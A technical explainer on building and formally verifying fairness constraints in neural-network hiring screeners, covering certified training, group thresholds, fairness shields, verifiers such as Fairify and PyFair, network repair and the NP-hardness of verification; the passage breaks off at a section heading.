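A final layer can enforce a rule about the output by replacing any value that breaks the rule with the nearest allowed one, an operation called projection. If the rule is that nobody without a nursing licence scores above 0.5, an unlicensed applicant's score of 0.62 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.3 stays the same. When a rule relates several outputs, the layer may have to change more than one. For example, a network might give an applicant a 0.4 chance of being a nurse and a 0.6 chance of being a senior nurse. Every senior nurse is a nurse, so the second number can't be higher than the first, and the nearest consistent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Both numbers may still be wrong, because the layer only guarantees that they are consistent.

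Projection is harder when the allowed set has gaps. If salary offers must lie between 30,000 and 35,000 or between 40,000 and 45,000, a prediction of 37,500 is equally close to both ranges, so a tiny change in the application can move the offer from 35,000 to 40,000. Flinkow and colleagues list several layers that guarantee logical constraints by design, including two that can handle sets with gaps, DRL and PAL.

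In *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, Nye (2025) derives whole networks from logical rules and describes violations as mathematically impossible. But the guarantee is exact only in the limit as a sharpness parameter, β, goes to infinity. Nye computes "x and y" as σ(β(x + y − 1.5)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For an applicant with a licence (x = 1) but no degree (y = 0), β = 10 gives 0.007 instead of 0. A larger β shrinks that error, but inputs of 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.5 at every β.

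Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Restricted decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would make the text violate a given grammar. This can prevent a screener from outputting anything except "interview" or "reject", but it can also distort the model's output. If the model gives "interview" a probability of 0.2, "reject" 0.1 and "unclear" 0.7, removing "unclear" raises the probability of "interview" to about 0.67. The screener will then usually recommend an interview where it would otherwise have usually answered "unclear". The grammar also doesn't limit what the choice between the two permitted words depends on.

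### Certified training

When no simple restriction on the weights can guarantee a rule, developers can calculate bounds on the model's output during training. Suppose part of a screener computes h = max(0, 0.6a + 0.2), where a is the applicant's sex, coded 0 or 1, and then computes a score of 0.7 − 0.3h. The threshold for passing is 0.5. An applicant with a = 0 scores 0.64. If a can be anything from 0 to 1, h lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the score between 0.46 and 0.64. Certified training penalises the worst case, 0.46, even though the actual applicant passes. Once training has reduced the weight on a from 0.6 to 0.2, the score lies between 0.58 and 0.64, which proves that this applicant passes whatever their sex.

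If only sex varies, running the network twice would be easier than computing bounds. Bounds are useful when the rule also lets experience vary, for example by up to a year, because there are then infinitely many cases to cover.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, describe three earlier methods that offer some form of guarantee. LCIFR trains a representation that places similar people close together, then certifies that the decision is the same for everyone close to a given applicant. Each new applicant therefore needs a new calculation. U-DIF gives a guarantee for distributions close to a given one. The third, which they call MILP, limits how far the output can move, but a score that moves by only 0.05 can still cross the decision threshold.

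### Fair from the first step

Zhang and Sun try to avoid these limits by starting with a network that already satisfies attribute invariance and training it in a way that preserves the property. A network whose weights are all zero is invariant because it gives everyone the same answer, but it hardly trains. They therefore use tiny random weights and check the result with a verifier called Fairify, which proved all six of their starting networks invariant in 2 to 38 minutes each. Trained networks are much harder to verify. Fairify spent 178 minutes on one that had 84.85% accuracy on census data. In that time it covered 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space, finding violations in 15 and reaching no answer on the other six.

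The second ingredient is randomised response, a technique from 1965. In each training step, the algorithm keeps a person's true attribute with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. Here k is the number of possible values, and γ is a setting that the developers solve for. With two sexes and γ = 0, p is one half, and the sex that the network sees is a coin toss.

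While the output doesn't depend on sex, training on a record with sex coded −1 and on the same record coded +1 changes the weight that multiplies sex by equal amounts in opposite directions. If a coin flip determines the code, these changes cancel on average and the weight stays where it was.

Zhang and Sun tested the method on six data sets with between 1,000 and 218,415 records. They changed the protected attribute of each person in the test data and counted how often the decision stayed the same. With their method, the decision never changed. The table shows the results of ordinary training for comparison.

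| Data and attribute | Decisions unchanged, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 96.36% | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| Bank marketing, age | 84.19% | 89.00% | 88.51% |
| German credit, gender | 87.00% | 75.50% | 75.00% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.11% | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Health claims, gender | 64.10% | 80.70% | 80.70% |
| Law school, gender | 25.60% | 84.41% | 84.40% |

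Accuracy falls by at most half a point except on COMPAS, where it falls by nearly five. Training on the census data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds.

Zhang and Sun prove only that a network is *expected* to remain fair after an update, though they call the trained networks proven fair. Their proof relies on an approximation that holds for very small steps. Real updates use batches of 64 records, and 64 coin tosses split evenly only about 10% of the time, so the weight on sex drifts a little with each batch. Zhang and Sun bound the chance of a large deviation in a single step, but training takes thousands of steps. They ran the verifier only on the starting networks and tested the trained ones on samples. Even if a test finds no violations among the 6,512 people in the census test data, the true violation rate could be up to about 0.05%,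 at 95% confidence.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a network that never receives the attribute. Such a network would satisfy the same formula exactly, without coin tosses. Zhang and Sun's method needs the attribute as a separate input, so a developer who can use the method could delete the attribute instead. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell what the method adds.

### Different thresholds for different groups

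Developers can also leave a trained model unchanged and change how the employer uses its scores, as Hardt and colleagues do with their group thresholds. For equal opportunity, one fixed threshold per group is enough. For example, developers might lower the women's threshold until the same share of qualified women and qualified men pass.

Equalized odds can require chance. Suppose the scores are less informative for women, so that at a false-positive rate of 0.2 the screener finds 80% of qualified men but only 70% of qualified women. Nothing can raise the women's figure without better data, so the men's has to come down. Suppose a strict threshold gives men a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a true-positive rate of 0.65, and a lenient one gives 0.6 and 0.9. Applying the strict threshold to a random 80% of men and the lenient one to the rest gives

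false positives: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

true positives: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.70

A man who scores between the two thresholds has a 20% chance of getting an interview. Of 250 qualified men, 175 now pass instead of 200, and no additional women pass.

Setting the thresholds requires past scores, groups and outcomes, and applying them requires each new applicant's score and protected attribute. A blind process forbids using the attribute. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) states the assumption that the true attribute is known for everyone, which fails if applicants decline to state it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes a version that works without the attribute, but it has to predict each person's group from the other features.

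### Fairness shields

Thresholds equalise rates between groups on average, but the rates can still differ in a single run of 100 applicants. A fairness shield is a program that monitors a screener's decisions as they happen and overrules some to keep the gap within a limit. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company in a bilingual country that must hire a balanced team and sees candidates one at a time.

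Suppose the selection rates of men and women may differ by at most 15 percentage points after 20 applicants. So far, 5 of 10 men and 3 of 9 women have passed. The last applicant is a woman, and the screener recommends rejecting her. Rejecting her would leave the rates at 50% for men and 30% for women, a gap of 20 points, so the shield passes her, which makes the women's rate 40%.

Earlier in the sequence, the shield has to weigh a change now against changes later. It calculates the lowest expected future cost v from a history H:

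v(H) = Σ P(x) × min[v(H, keep), v(H, change) + c]

The sum runs over possible next applicants x, and c is the penalty for overruling the screener. At the end, v is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite otherwise, so the shield never makes a choice that could force a violation. The calculation is fast because it needs only four counts: how many men and women have applied, and how many of each have passed.

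Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard data sets. No shielded run broke the limit, while models without shields broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than 9 percentage points in every combination reported, but enforcing equal opportunity lowered it by up to 60. The equal-opportunity shield also requires feedback after each decision on whether the applicant was qualified, which rules it out for most hiring.

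A shield that treats each period separately can lose its guarantee over time. Suppose 90 men and 10 women apply in January and 10% of each group pass, then 10 men and 90 women apply in February and half of each group pass. The pass rates are equal within each month, but over both months 14% of men and 46% of women have passed. Shields that take earlier periods into account do better, though their guarantee still depends on enough people from each group applying.

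*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces these abrupt corrections with random ones that become more likely as the imbalance grows. In a simple version with a target rate of 50%, the shield reverses 4% of the decisions that would raise the running rate when that rate is 60%, and 36% when it is 80%. The rate stays within a tolerated range with high probability and approaches the target in the long run, as long as the screener's own behaviour doesn't change. In tests of 500 decisions each, the average final gap was 2.6 points with the new shield and 7.2 with the earlier shield that remembers past periods. But the new shield overruled about 25 decisions and the earlier one about six.

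### Is this unequal treatment?

The woman in the shield example got her interview because she was a woman and because of who had applied before her. A man with the same application would have been rejected. Shields therefore violate attribute invariance, as group thresholds do.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue for using the protected attribute openly rather than using it in training and hiding it from the finished model. An employer that wants to narrow a gap in selection rates with the least loss of accuracy should accept the rejected women most likely to be qualified and reject the accepted men least likely to be, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group. A model that cannot see the attribute can at best match the accuracy of this approach at the same selection rates.

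The blind model also has to rely on proxies for sex. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired only on experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. They added hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring but longer among women, and trained a blind model to equalise hiring rates, which it did by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their jobs because their hair was short, and some long-haired men benefited.

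They found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to simulate bias. The constrained blind model turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them women's. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Using separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

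*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) agrees with this criticism and adds that the incentives such a model creates may amplify the injustice it is meant to correct. An employer could answer that it would never give a screener data on hair length. But once the employer removes every feature that indicates sex, a blind model can narrow the gap only by accepting or rejecting nearly everyone.

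The accuracy argument does not settle whether unequal thresholds are acceptable, because it depends on the premise that the employer should narrow the gap. Someone who objects to any decision based on sex can reject that premise. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of such thresholds is debated and that people may see them as discrimination in some settings. Their case against the blind alternative is stronger, because a rule that favors applicants for resembling women also treats people differently by sex, and does so less accurately.

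### What the form of a model can guarantee

Designers can build in rules about how a model responds to its inputs, such as invariance, monotonicity and limits on the output. They can't build in demographic parity unless they fix or monitor the applicant pool. If a screener judges each applicant separately and gives two kinds of applicant different chances of passing, it violates parity in a pool where all the men are of one kind and all the women are of the other, because the men and women then have different expected pass rates. Only a screener that gives everyone the same chance satisfies parity in every pool. Equalized odds has the same problem, and counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that the network's architecture does not supply.

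Even the rules that designers can build into a model apply to its input numbers regardless of what those numbers measure. A monotone network, for example, never lowers a candidate's score when only the experience value increases. If the résumé-reading software counts only uninterrupted employment, a woman who took parental leave gets a lower experience value than a man with the same years of work, and the proof of monotonicity still holds.

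Invariance also does not prevent the deliberate use of proxies. In the extreme case that Lipton and colleagues consider, some function g computes sex from the other features x. Any rule f(x, sex) can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking sex as an input. The rewritten rule passes every check of attribute invariance, and only someone who knows what the features mean can tell that it discriminates.

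## How does a verifier prove that a trained network obeys a constraint?

When a screener receives sex as an input, a verifier tries to settle whether sex changes the decision for any possible applicant.

The following network is small enough to check by hand:

f(x, z) = 2x − max(0, x + 0.5z − 0.75)

Here x is a test result between 0 and 1, z is 0 for men and 1 for women, and the employer hires anyone who scores at least 1. For a man with a test result of 0.6, the maximum is 0, so he scores 1.2 and the employer hires him. For a woman with the same result, the maximum is 0.35, so she scores 0.85 and the employer rejects her.

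### Two copies of one network

A verifier doesn't know in advance that 0.6 is the place to look. It joins two copies of the network, gives both the same x, and gives them different values of the protected attribute, z and z′. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, write out the construction for networks of any depth. The joined network takes the input (z, x, z′), and its first layer contains the original weights twice. In the example, the inputs to the two ReLU units are

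a = 0.5z + x + 0z′ − 0.75

b = 0z + x + 0.5z′ − 0.75

Both units take x as input, but one takes z as the protected attribute and the other takes z′. Zero weights keep the two copies of the network separate in all later layers, and a final node outputs 1 if their decisions differ and 0 if they agree. Huang and colleagues prove that the original network violates attribute invariance exactly when some valid input with z ≠ z′ makes that node output 1.

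The verifier needs conditions that define a valid input. For example, if an application form stores the applicant's highest degree as five yes-or-no inputs, exactly one of them must be 1. Without that condition, the verifier can return a counterexample in which the applicant has three highest degrees.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, express the check as a query with four conditions: every feature lies within its bounds, the two copies agree on all unprotected features, they differ on a protected one, and one copy's output y is positive while the other's is negative. Many networks convert y into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which exceeds 0.5 exactly when y is positive, so the solver can check the sign of y without handling the exponential. The query describes a violation, so any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists certifies that the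 network obeys the constraint.

Biswas and Rajan also allow relaxed and targeted queries. A relaxed query lets other features differ slightly, for example age by up to five years, and a network that passes it also passes the strict query. A targeted query covers only some people, such as those with at least a high-school education.

### Splitting into cases

A ReLU unit is inactive and outputs zero when its input is zero or less. Otherwise it is active and outputs its input unchanged. For any one combination of active and inactive units, the network is linear, so a solver can settle the query exactly. With z = 0 and z′ = 1, the two units in the example have inputs a = x − 0.75 and b = x − 0.25, which gives four combinations.

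| Unit a | Unit b | Possible x | Man's score | Woman's score | Different decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 0.25 | 2x | 2x | No, both score below 1 |
| Inactive | Active | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2x | x + 0.25 | Yes, from 0.5 up to 0.75 |
| Active | Inactive | None | | | |
| Active | Active | 0.75 to 1 | x + 0.75 | x + 0.25 | No, both score at least 1 |

When only unit b is active, a man needs a test result of 0.5 and a woman needs 0.75. Every result from 0.5 up to 0.75 is a counterexample, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds. To certify a network, the solver has to rule out every combination of active and inactive units.

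Two copies of a network with 50 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, about 10³⁰, so solvers try to avoid listing them all. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, starts by treating each unit's input and output as unrelated variables. It then repairs the pairs that break the max(0, x) rule one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if the repairs keep failing.

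Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, chooses its cases by running the network. It runs a concrete pair of applicants, records which units are active, and uses a solver to find a pair that would switch one of them on or off. It then runs the new pair and repeats. This method is called concolic testing because it combines concrete runs with symbolic reasoning. It amounts to a proof only if the tool works through every reachable combination of active and inactive units.

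### Switches and inequalities

A mixed-integer program describes both states of a unit in one set of inequalities. Each unit gets a switch η, which must be 0 for inactive or 1 for active. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the standard form. For unit b, whose input lies between −0.25 and 0.75, the output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0

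h ≥ x − 0.25

h ≤ 0.75η

h ≤ x − 0.25 + 0.25(1 − η)

If η is 0, the third line forces h to 0, and the second then allows only test results up to 0.25. If η is 1, the second and fourth lines force h to equal x − 0.25, and the first then allows only test results of at least 0.25. Unit a follows the same pattern, with bounds of −0.75 and 0.25.

A program of this kind can search for the worst violation instead of just any violation. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) search for the largest difference between the two copies' outputs. In the example, the largest difference is 0.5, which occurs at x = 0.8 among other values. A man with that result scores 1.55 and a woman 1.05, so the employer hires both. A limit on differences in score is therefore a separate rule from a ban on different decisions, and the bounds below concern the limit on scores.

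To avoid trying every setting of the switches, the solver first lets each η take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes linear and quick to solve, but it also allows combinations that no applicant can produce, which raises the maximum from 0.5 to 0.5625. This bound proves that sex never changes a score by more than 0.6. To prove a limit of 0.52, the solver has to set some switches to 0 or 1.

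### Intervals and lines

Bounds on a network's output can sometimes settle a rule without any search. The term 2x is the same for men and women, so it cancels in the difference between their scores:

f(x, 0) − f(x, 1) = max(0, x − 0.25) − max(0, x − 0.75)

For x between 0 and 1, the first maximum lies between 0 and 0.75 and the second between 0 and 0.25. Interval bounds use only these two ranges, so they put the difference between 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, while the true range is 0 to 0.5. A difference of 0.75 would require x to be 1 in the first term and no more than 0.75 in the second. If 2x is not cancelled first, the same method gives a range of −2.25 to 2.75.

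Such bounds are sound, since the true difference always lies inside them. But they can't prove that the network obeys the limit of 0.6, even though it does.

Linear bounds keep track of x. The graph of max(0, x − 0.25) bends upward, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints, which is 0.75x. It also lies above the line s(x − 0.25) for any slope s between 0 and 1. In the same way, max(0, x − 0.75) lies between t(x − 0.75) and 0.25x for any slope t between 0 and 1. Combining the lines gives

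difference ≤ 0.75x − t(x − 0.75)

difference ≥ s(x − 0.25) − 0.25x

With t = 0.75 and s = 0.25, x cancels out of both lines, and the difference lies between −0.0625 and 0.5625, which proves the limit of 0.6. Slopes of 0 or 1 would give bounds no better than the intervals. Vidal and Ferry describe a family of methods that began with CROWN, which passes such lines through a whole network. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes step by step, much as training improves weights.

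The gain on real networks can be large. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 40 queries about networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Interval bounds proved none of them, while a method that keeps linear relations between the numbers proved 19, in less than a second each on average.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to show whether the network obeys a rule, the verifier can divide the set of applicants and compute new bounds for each part. In the example, it is natural to divide the set at 0.25 and 0.75, where the units switch.

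| Test result | Difference in score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | (x − 0.25) − 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | (x − 0.25) − (x − 0.75) | 0.5 |

Together the three parts give the exact range, 0 to 0.5, which proves that the limit of 0.52 holds. Interval bounds alone give 0.25 to 0.75 on the last part, because they don't account for x cancelling. The verifier would have to cut that part further, into 13 slices, to bring the upper bound below 0.52.

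This method is called branch and bound. Unlike plain case-splitting, it divides only the parts that its bounds leave undecided, so one good bound can rule out millions of combinations. According to Vidal and Ferry, all the leading general-purpose verifiers now combine it with fast bounds such as CROWN's.

*FairQuant* computes its bound on the share of fairly treated inputs this way, by adding up the parts it can certify. For the example network, a complete run would classify 75% of possible test results as safe and 25% as unsafe.

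### A network that never sees the attribute

Suppose the developers remove sex from the example, which leaves

g(x) = 2x − max(0, x − 0.75)

The two copies now receive identical inputs, so the network passes without any search. It passes even if every man who applies has a test result of at least 0.6 and every woman has at most 0.4, in which case g hires only the men.

Passing verification also doesn't show how the training data shaped the network's weights. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, look for a few training labels that, if changed before retraining, would reverse the decision about a particular person. They can apply the search even to people whose decision would stay the same if their protected attribute changed. For example, a woman may have been rejected because of a few biased past decisions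 in the training data, even if the network would also have rejected her as a man.

How long it takes to prove that a network ignores an input depends on the verifier. Huang and colleagues took five networks that predict credit risk and set all the weights leaving the age input to zero, so that age could not affect the predictions. Checking that those weights are zero would prove this immediately for all five networks. PyFair took 1,798 and 40 seconds to prove it for the two smallest, which had 23 and 24 neurons, and timed out after 1,800 seconds on the other three, which had between 64 and 138.

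### Verifiers on trained networks

Biswas and Rajan assembled the 25 networks that later researchers have mostly used. The networks have 10 to 318 neurons and predict income from American census data, customers' responses to a bank's marketing, or credit risk in Germany. None concerns hiring, although inputs such as education, occupation and age resemble those of a simple applicant screener.

A general-purpose solver called Z3 settled the two-copy query for only one of the 25 networks, with up to 30 hours for each. To make the query easier, Fairify first divides the input space into parts, up to 16,000 of them for the census networks. One part might contain people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Many neurons are always inactive within such a small part, and Fairify removes them without changing the network's decisions there. In one census network it removed 86% of the neurons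 for that part, and the solver found a counterexample in 21 seconds. The counterexample was an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week, which suggests that counterexamples may not resemble typical applicants much.

If the solver still cannot reach an answer, Fairify also removes neurons that were inactive in its simulations and whose values look unimportant. Removing them can change the network's decisions, so the result holds only for the reduced network. A developer who wants to rely on that result has to use the reduced network instead of the original.

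Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each and found a violation in all 19. A violation in any part fails the whole network, so certifying a network requires a proof for every part. The results for separate parts are still useful. For one of the bank's networks, Fairify settled 508 of 510 parts and certified 394 of them, so the developers know for which customers age can change the prediction. With more time and smaller parts, Fairify found violations in three of the six networks it had left undecided.

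Huang and colleagues searched the same 25 networks more simply, by starting from up to 1,500 records and varying only the protected attribute. They then used PyFair's two-copy network to vary several protected attributes at once.

| Method | Networks | Violation found | Reported as certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 alone, 30 hours | 25 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Fairify, 30 minutes | 25 | 19 | 0 | 6 |
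| Search from single records | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| PyFair, two copies | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| HyFair, from Akash and colleagues | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Fairify and the search from single records together found violations in 24 of the 25 networks. The lack of certificates is therefore only partly due to weaknesses in the verifiers, since ordinary training on these data almost never produced a network that satisfies attribute invariance. Fairify could certify the nearly blank networks that Zhang and Sun start their training from.

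A test on random records can miss violations that a solver-based search finds. Huang and colleagues drew 100 samples of 100 records and changed the protected attribute in each record. For four of the bank's networks, the rate of changed decisions was zero, but the solver-based search found a violation in all four. They also examined three census networks that earlier methods had retrained to reduce bias. Retraining had cut the sampled rate from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but all three networks still had at least one violation.

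A single violation shows little about how badly a network behaves, so Akash and colleagues try to measure the severity. They fix a person's other features, run the network with every combination of protected attributes, and count the distinct scores, treating scores as distinct if they differ by more than 0.05. They call the result a discrimination cluster. Their method, HyFair, uses a mixed-integer program to find a first violation, then searches at random for people with more distinct scores. In one census network with 121 neurons and 90 combinations of protected attributes, the worst cases had 19 distinct scores. Such a person could get almost any score between 0 and 1 depending on attributes that should not count. These cases were rare, about four among 2,245 violations.

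HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of 20 networks, but its two certificates are doubtful. Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified two bank networks as fair within the tolerance of 0.05, yet Fairify found violations in both during the same comparison. The tolerance might explain the conflict for one network, because a score that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 is within it but still reverses the decision. In the other network, some customers' scores fell into about five distinct groups, which is hard to reconcile with the certificate.

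FairNNV, a part of NNV3, gives certificates for individual people. It represents a set of inputs as a central point, directions in which the point may move, and linear limits on that movement. It then calculates the network's outputs for the whole set. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on two networks trained on the census data, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50.

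| How far other features may vary | People certified, 16 + 8 neurons | People certified, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 89% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

The time per person rose from under a second to 5.5 seconds for the first network and 99 seconds for the second. Only the later rows need a verifier, because for a yes-or-no attribute, running the network once with each value would be enough to check the first row.

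The decline in those rows may not reflect discrimination, because once other features may vary, anyone close enough to the threshold fails the check even if the network ignores the protected attribute. The network g above rejects an applicant with a test result of 0.48 and hires one with 0.52, so no applicant near 0.5 can get a certificate with a margin of 0.05. A certified share of 22% is therefore not a measure of bias, since applicants can fail because the network is sensitive to other features as well as to the protected attribute.

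### Repairing a network

As Zhang and Sun point out, verification does not make a network fairer. Developers can retrain with the counterexamples, but must then verify the new network from the start. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a single procedure that uses bounds to change the weights and prove the result.

ProF begins with a set of people, 100 in the experiments. It adjusts every layer except the last to narrow the bounds on those layers' output when the protected attribute varies. It then uses a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each person's whole range of scores on one side of the threshold. Ma and colleagues use linear bounds for this step because interval bounds would force larger changes to account for combinations of values that no input can produce.

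We can try the second step alone on the example network. For a test result of 0.6, the scores are 1.2 for a man and 0.85 for a woman. The smallest repair to the last layer adds 0.15 to every score. This raises the woman's score to exactly 1, so both are hired, and the repair is provably correct for that test result. But men now need a test result of only 0.425 to be hired, while women need 0.6. The repair reduces the total number of violations but introduces new ones. For example, the employer would previously have rejected both a man and a woman with 0.45, and now it hires only the man.

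Ma and colleagues therefore also counted violations outside the chosen 100, for nine combinations of data set and attribute from the census, bank, German credit and COMPAS data. Among the chosen people, the repaired networks had no violations, as the proof guarantees. Across the full data sets, the average share of people with a violation fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, and accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. The best competing method reduced the share to 3.02% and lowered accuracy by 3.32 points. ProF took 18 seconds on average. Because the proof covers only the 100 people, the 0.43% is measured rather than proven, and an employer would still need a verifier to find where the remaining violations are.

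Another option, described by Vidal and Ferry, is to check each decision when the network makes it. A solver searches for a version of the applicant that differs only in the protected attribute and gets a different result, and the program can then change the decision so that all versions get the same one. An attribute with two values hardly needs a solver, because the employer can score every application as a man's and as a woman's and hire if either version passes. In the example, everyone with a test result of at least 0.5 then gets the job. The combined procedure satisfies attribute invariance for all applicants, which is more than ProF proves, though it applies the more lenient standard by design.

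### Proving a rule about groups

Demographic parity also depends on who applies. If test results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both sexes, an employer using the example network hires 50% of men and 25% of women, but the rates will differ in another applicant pool. A verifier of group criteria therefore takes a second input, a population model, which describes how likely each kind of applicant is. For equalized odds, the population model must also describe who is qualified.

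FairSquare, a tool from 2017, adds up the probability of the region where the network outputs "yes". Vidal and Ferry explain that it uses a solver to find non-overlapping boxes that lie entirely inside this region, and that each box raises the lower bound on the selection rate. Each box in the region where the network outputs "no" reduces the upper bound.

In the example, the boxes are intervals. Suppose the solver has shown that the network hires all women with results from 0.8 to 1 and rejects all those with results from 0 to 0.7. If the results are evenly spread, the women's hiring rate is between 20% and 30%. If similar boxes put the men's rate between 48% and 52%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is at most 0.30/0.48 = 0.625. FairSquare could stop there, because the network fails the four-fifths rule whatever the exact rates are.

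The boxes are exact, but their number grows quickly as features are added. VeriFair, by Bastani and colleagues, instead samples applicants from the population model. Justicia, from 2021, turns the question into a logic problem in which some variables are random. In 2025 Boetius and colleagues adapted branch and bound to divide the input space and compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that the network outputs yes.

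All of these methods take the population model as given. Suppose the developers base theirs on an earlier year, when few women applied and those who did were strong. In their model, men's results spread evenly from 0 to 1 and women's from 0.5 to 1. Under this model, the network hires exactly half of each group, so FairSquare could prove demographic parity. If women with the full range of results apply the next year, the network hires 25% of them. The proof is still correct for the population model, but the model no longer matches the applicants. VeriFair has the same problem, because drawing more samples from the wrong model only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

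Developers can leave a margin for errors in the model. Suppose they are confident that the model misjudges the probability of any group of outcomes by at most 5 percentage points for each sex. If the model gives a selection rate of 50% for both sexes, the true rates are at worst 45% for women and 55% for men, a ratio of 0.82, which still satisfies the four-fifths rule. With an error of 6 points, the ratio could drop to 0.79, so compliance is no longer guaranteed. The employer needs data on the people who actually apply to support a figure such as 5 points, so even a formal proof about groups depends partly on statistics.

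## What limits what a verifier can prove?

PyFair ran out of time on networks with as few as 64 neurons, even though age had no effect on their outputs. Better software could prove this, but some limits apply to every verifier.

### A logical puzzle written as a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking a ReLU network is at least as hard as solving a well-known kind of logical puzzle. For example, suppose an employer has to choose an interview panel from Ana, Ben and Cara, under three conditions:

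- Ana or Ben must attend;
- if Ana attends, Cara must attend too;
- Ben and Cara can't both attend.

Write a, b and c for the three people, with 1 for attending and 0 for staying away. Each condition becomes a ReLU unit that outputs 0 if the panel meets the condition and 1 if it doesn't:

h₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a − c)

h₃ = max(0, b + c − 1)

The network's first output, y₁ = 1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃, is 1 if the panel meets every condition and 0 or less otherwise. A panel of Ana and Cara gives 1, and adding Ben lowers the output to 0.

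The inputs could also lie between 0 and 1. If all three people's inputs are 0.5, every unit outputs 0 and y₁ is 1, although a person can only attend or not attend. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) rule this out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* with a second output, y₂, which is the sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over the three people. Each term is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive if x is in between. With 0.5 for everyone, y₂ is 1.5.

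The employer can now give a verifier the rule "no input between 0 and 1 produces y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0". Any counterexample is a panel that meets every condition, and a proof of the rule would show that no such panel exists. The same method turns any puzzle of this kind into a network, with one hidden unit for each condition and two for each person. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

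The original proof by Katz and colleagues has an error in its formula for y₂, which is meant to keep x close to 0 or 1. The proof sets y₂ = max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small number such as 0.1, and requires y₂ to be at most ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement; x = 0.5, for example, gives y₂ = 0. Manino and colleagues replaced the formula, and the theorem holds with the new one.

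### NP-completeness

The puzzle is NP-complete if it can have any number of people and its conditions can involve three of them at a time. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The program checks a panel by going through the conditions and a counterexample by running the network. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving all the others. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

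*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several questions about whether a ReLU network obeys a rule on all inputs are co-NP-complete, which means they are the complements of NP-complete problems. A single input is enough to prove a violation, but as far as anyone knows, a proof that none exists may have to be extremely long.

Verification is difficult because the slope of the network's function changes abruptly at some points. Bollig points out that if every unit passed on its input unchanged, the problem would reduce to linear programming, which solvers handle quickly.

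Limiting the number of inputs doesn't necessarily make verification easier. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version of the hardness result for networks with one input, by encoding a whole solution in the digits of one number. In base 4, with the digit 1 for attending and 3 for staying away, the panel of Ana and Cara has the digits 1, 3, 1, which give the number 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. A panel chosen from 100 people would need 200 binary digits, far more than the 32 that most networks use for a number. But if a network has a single 32-bit input, a program can try all 4.3 billion values.

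### What hardness means for a real screener

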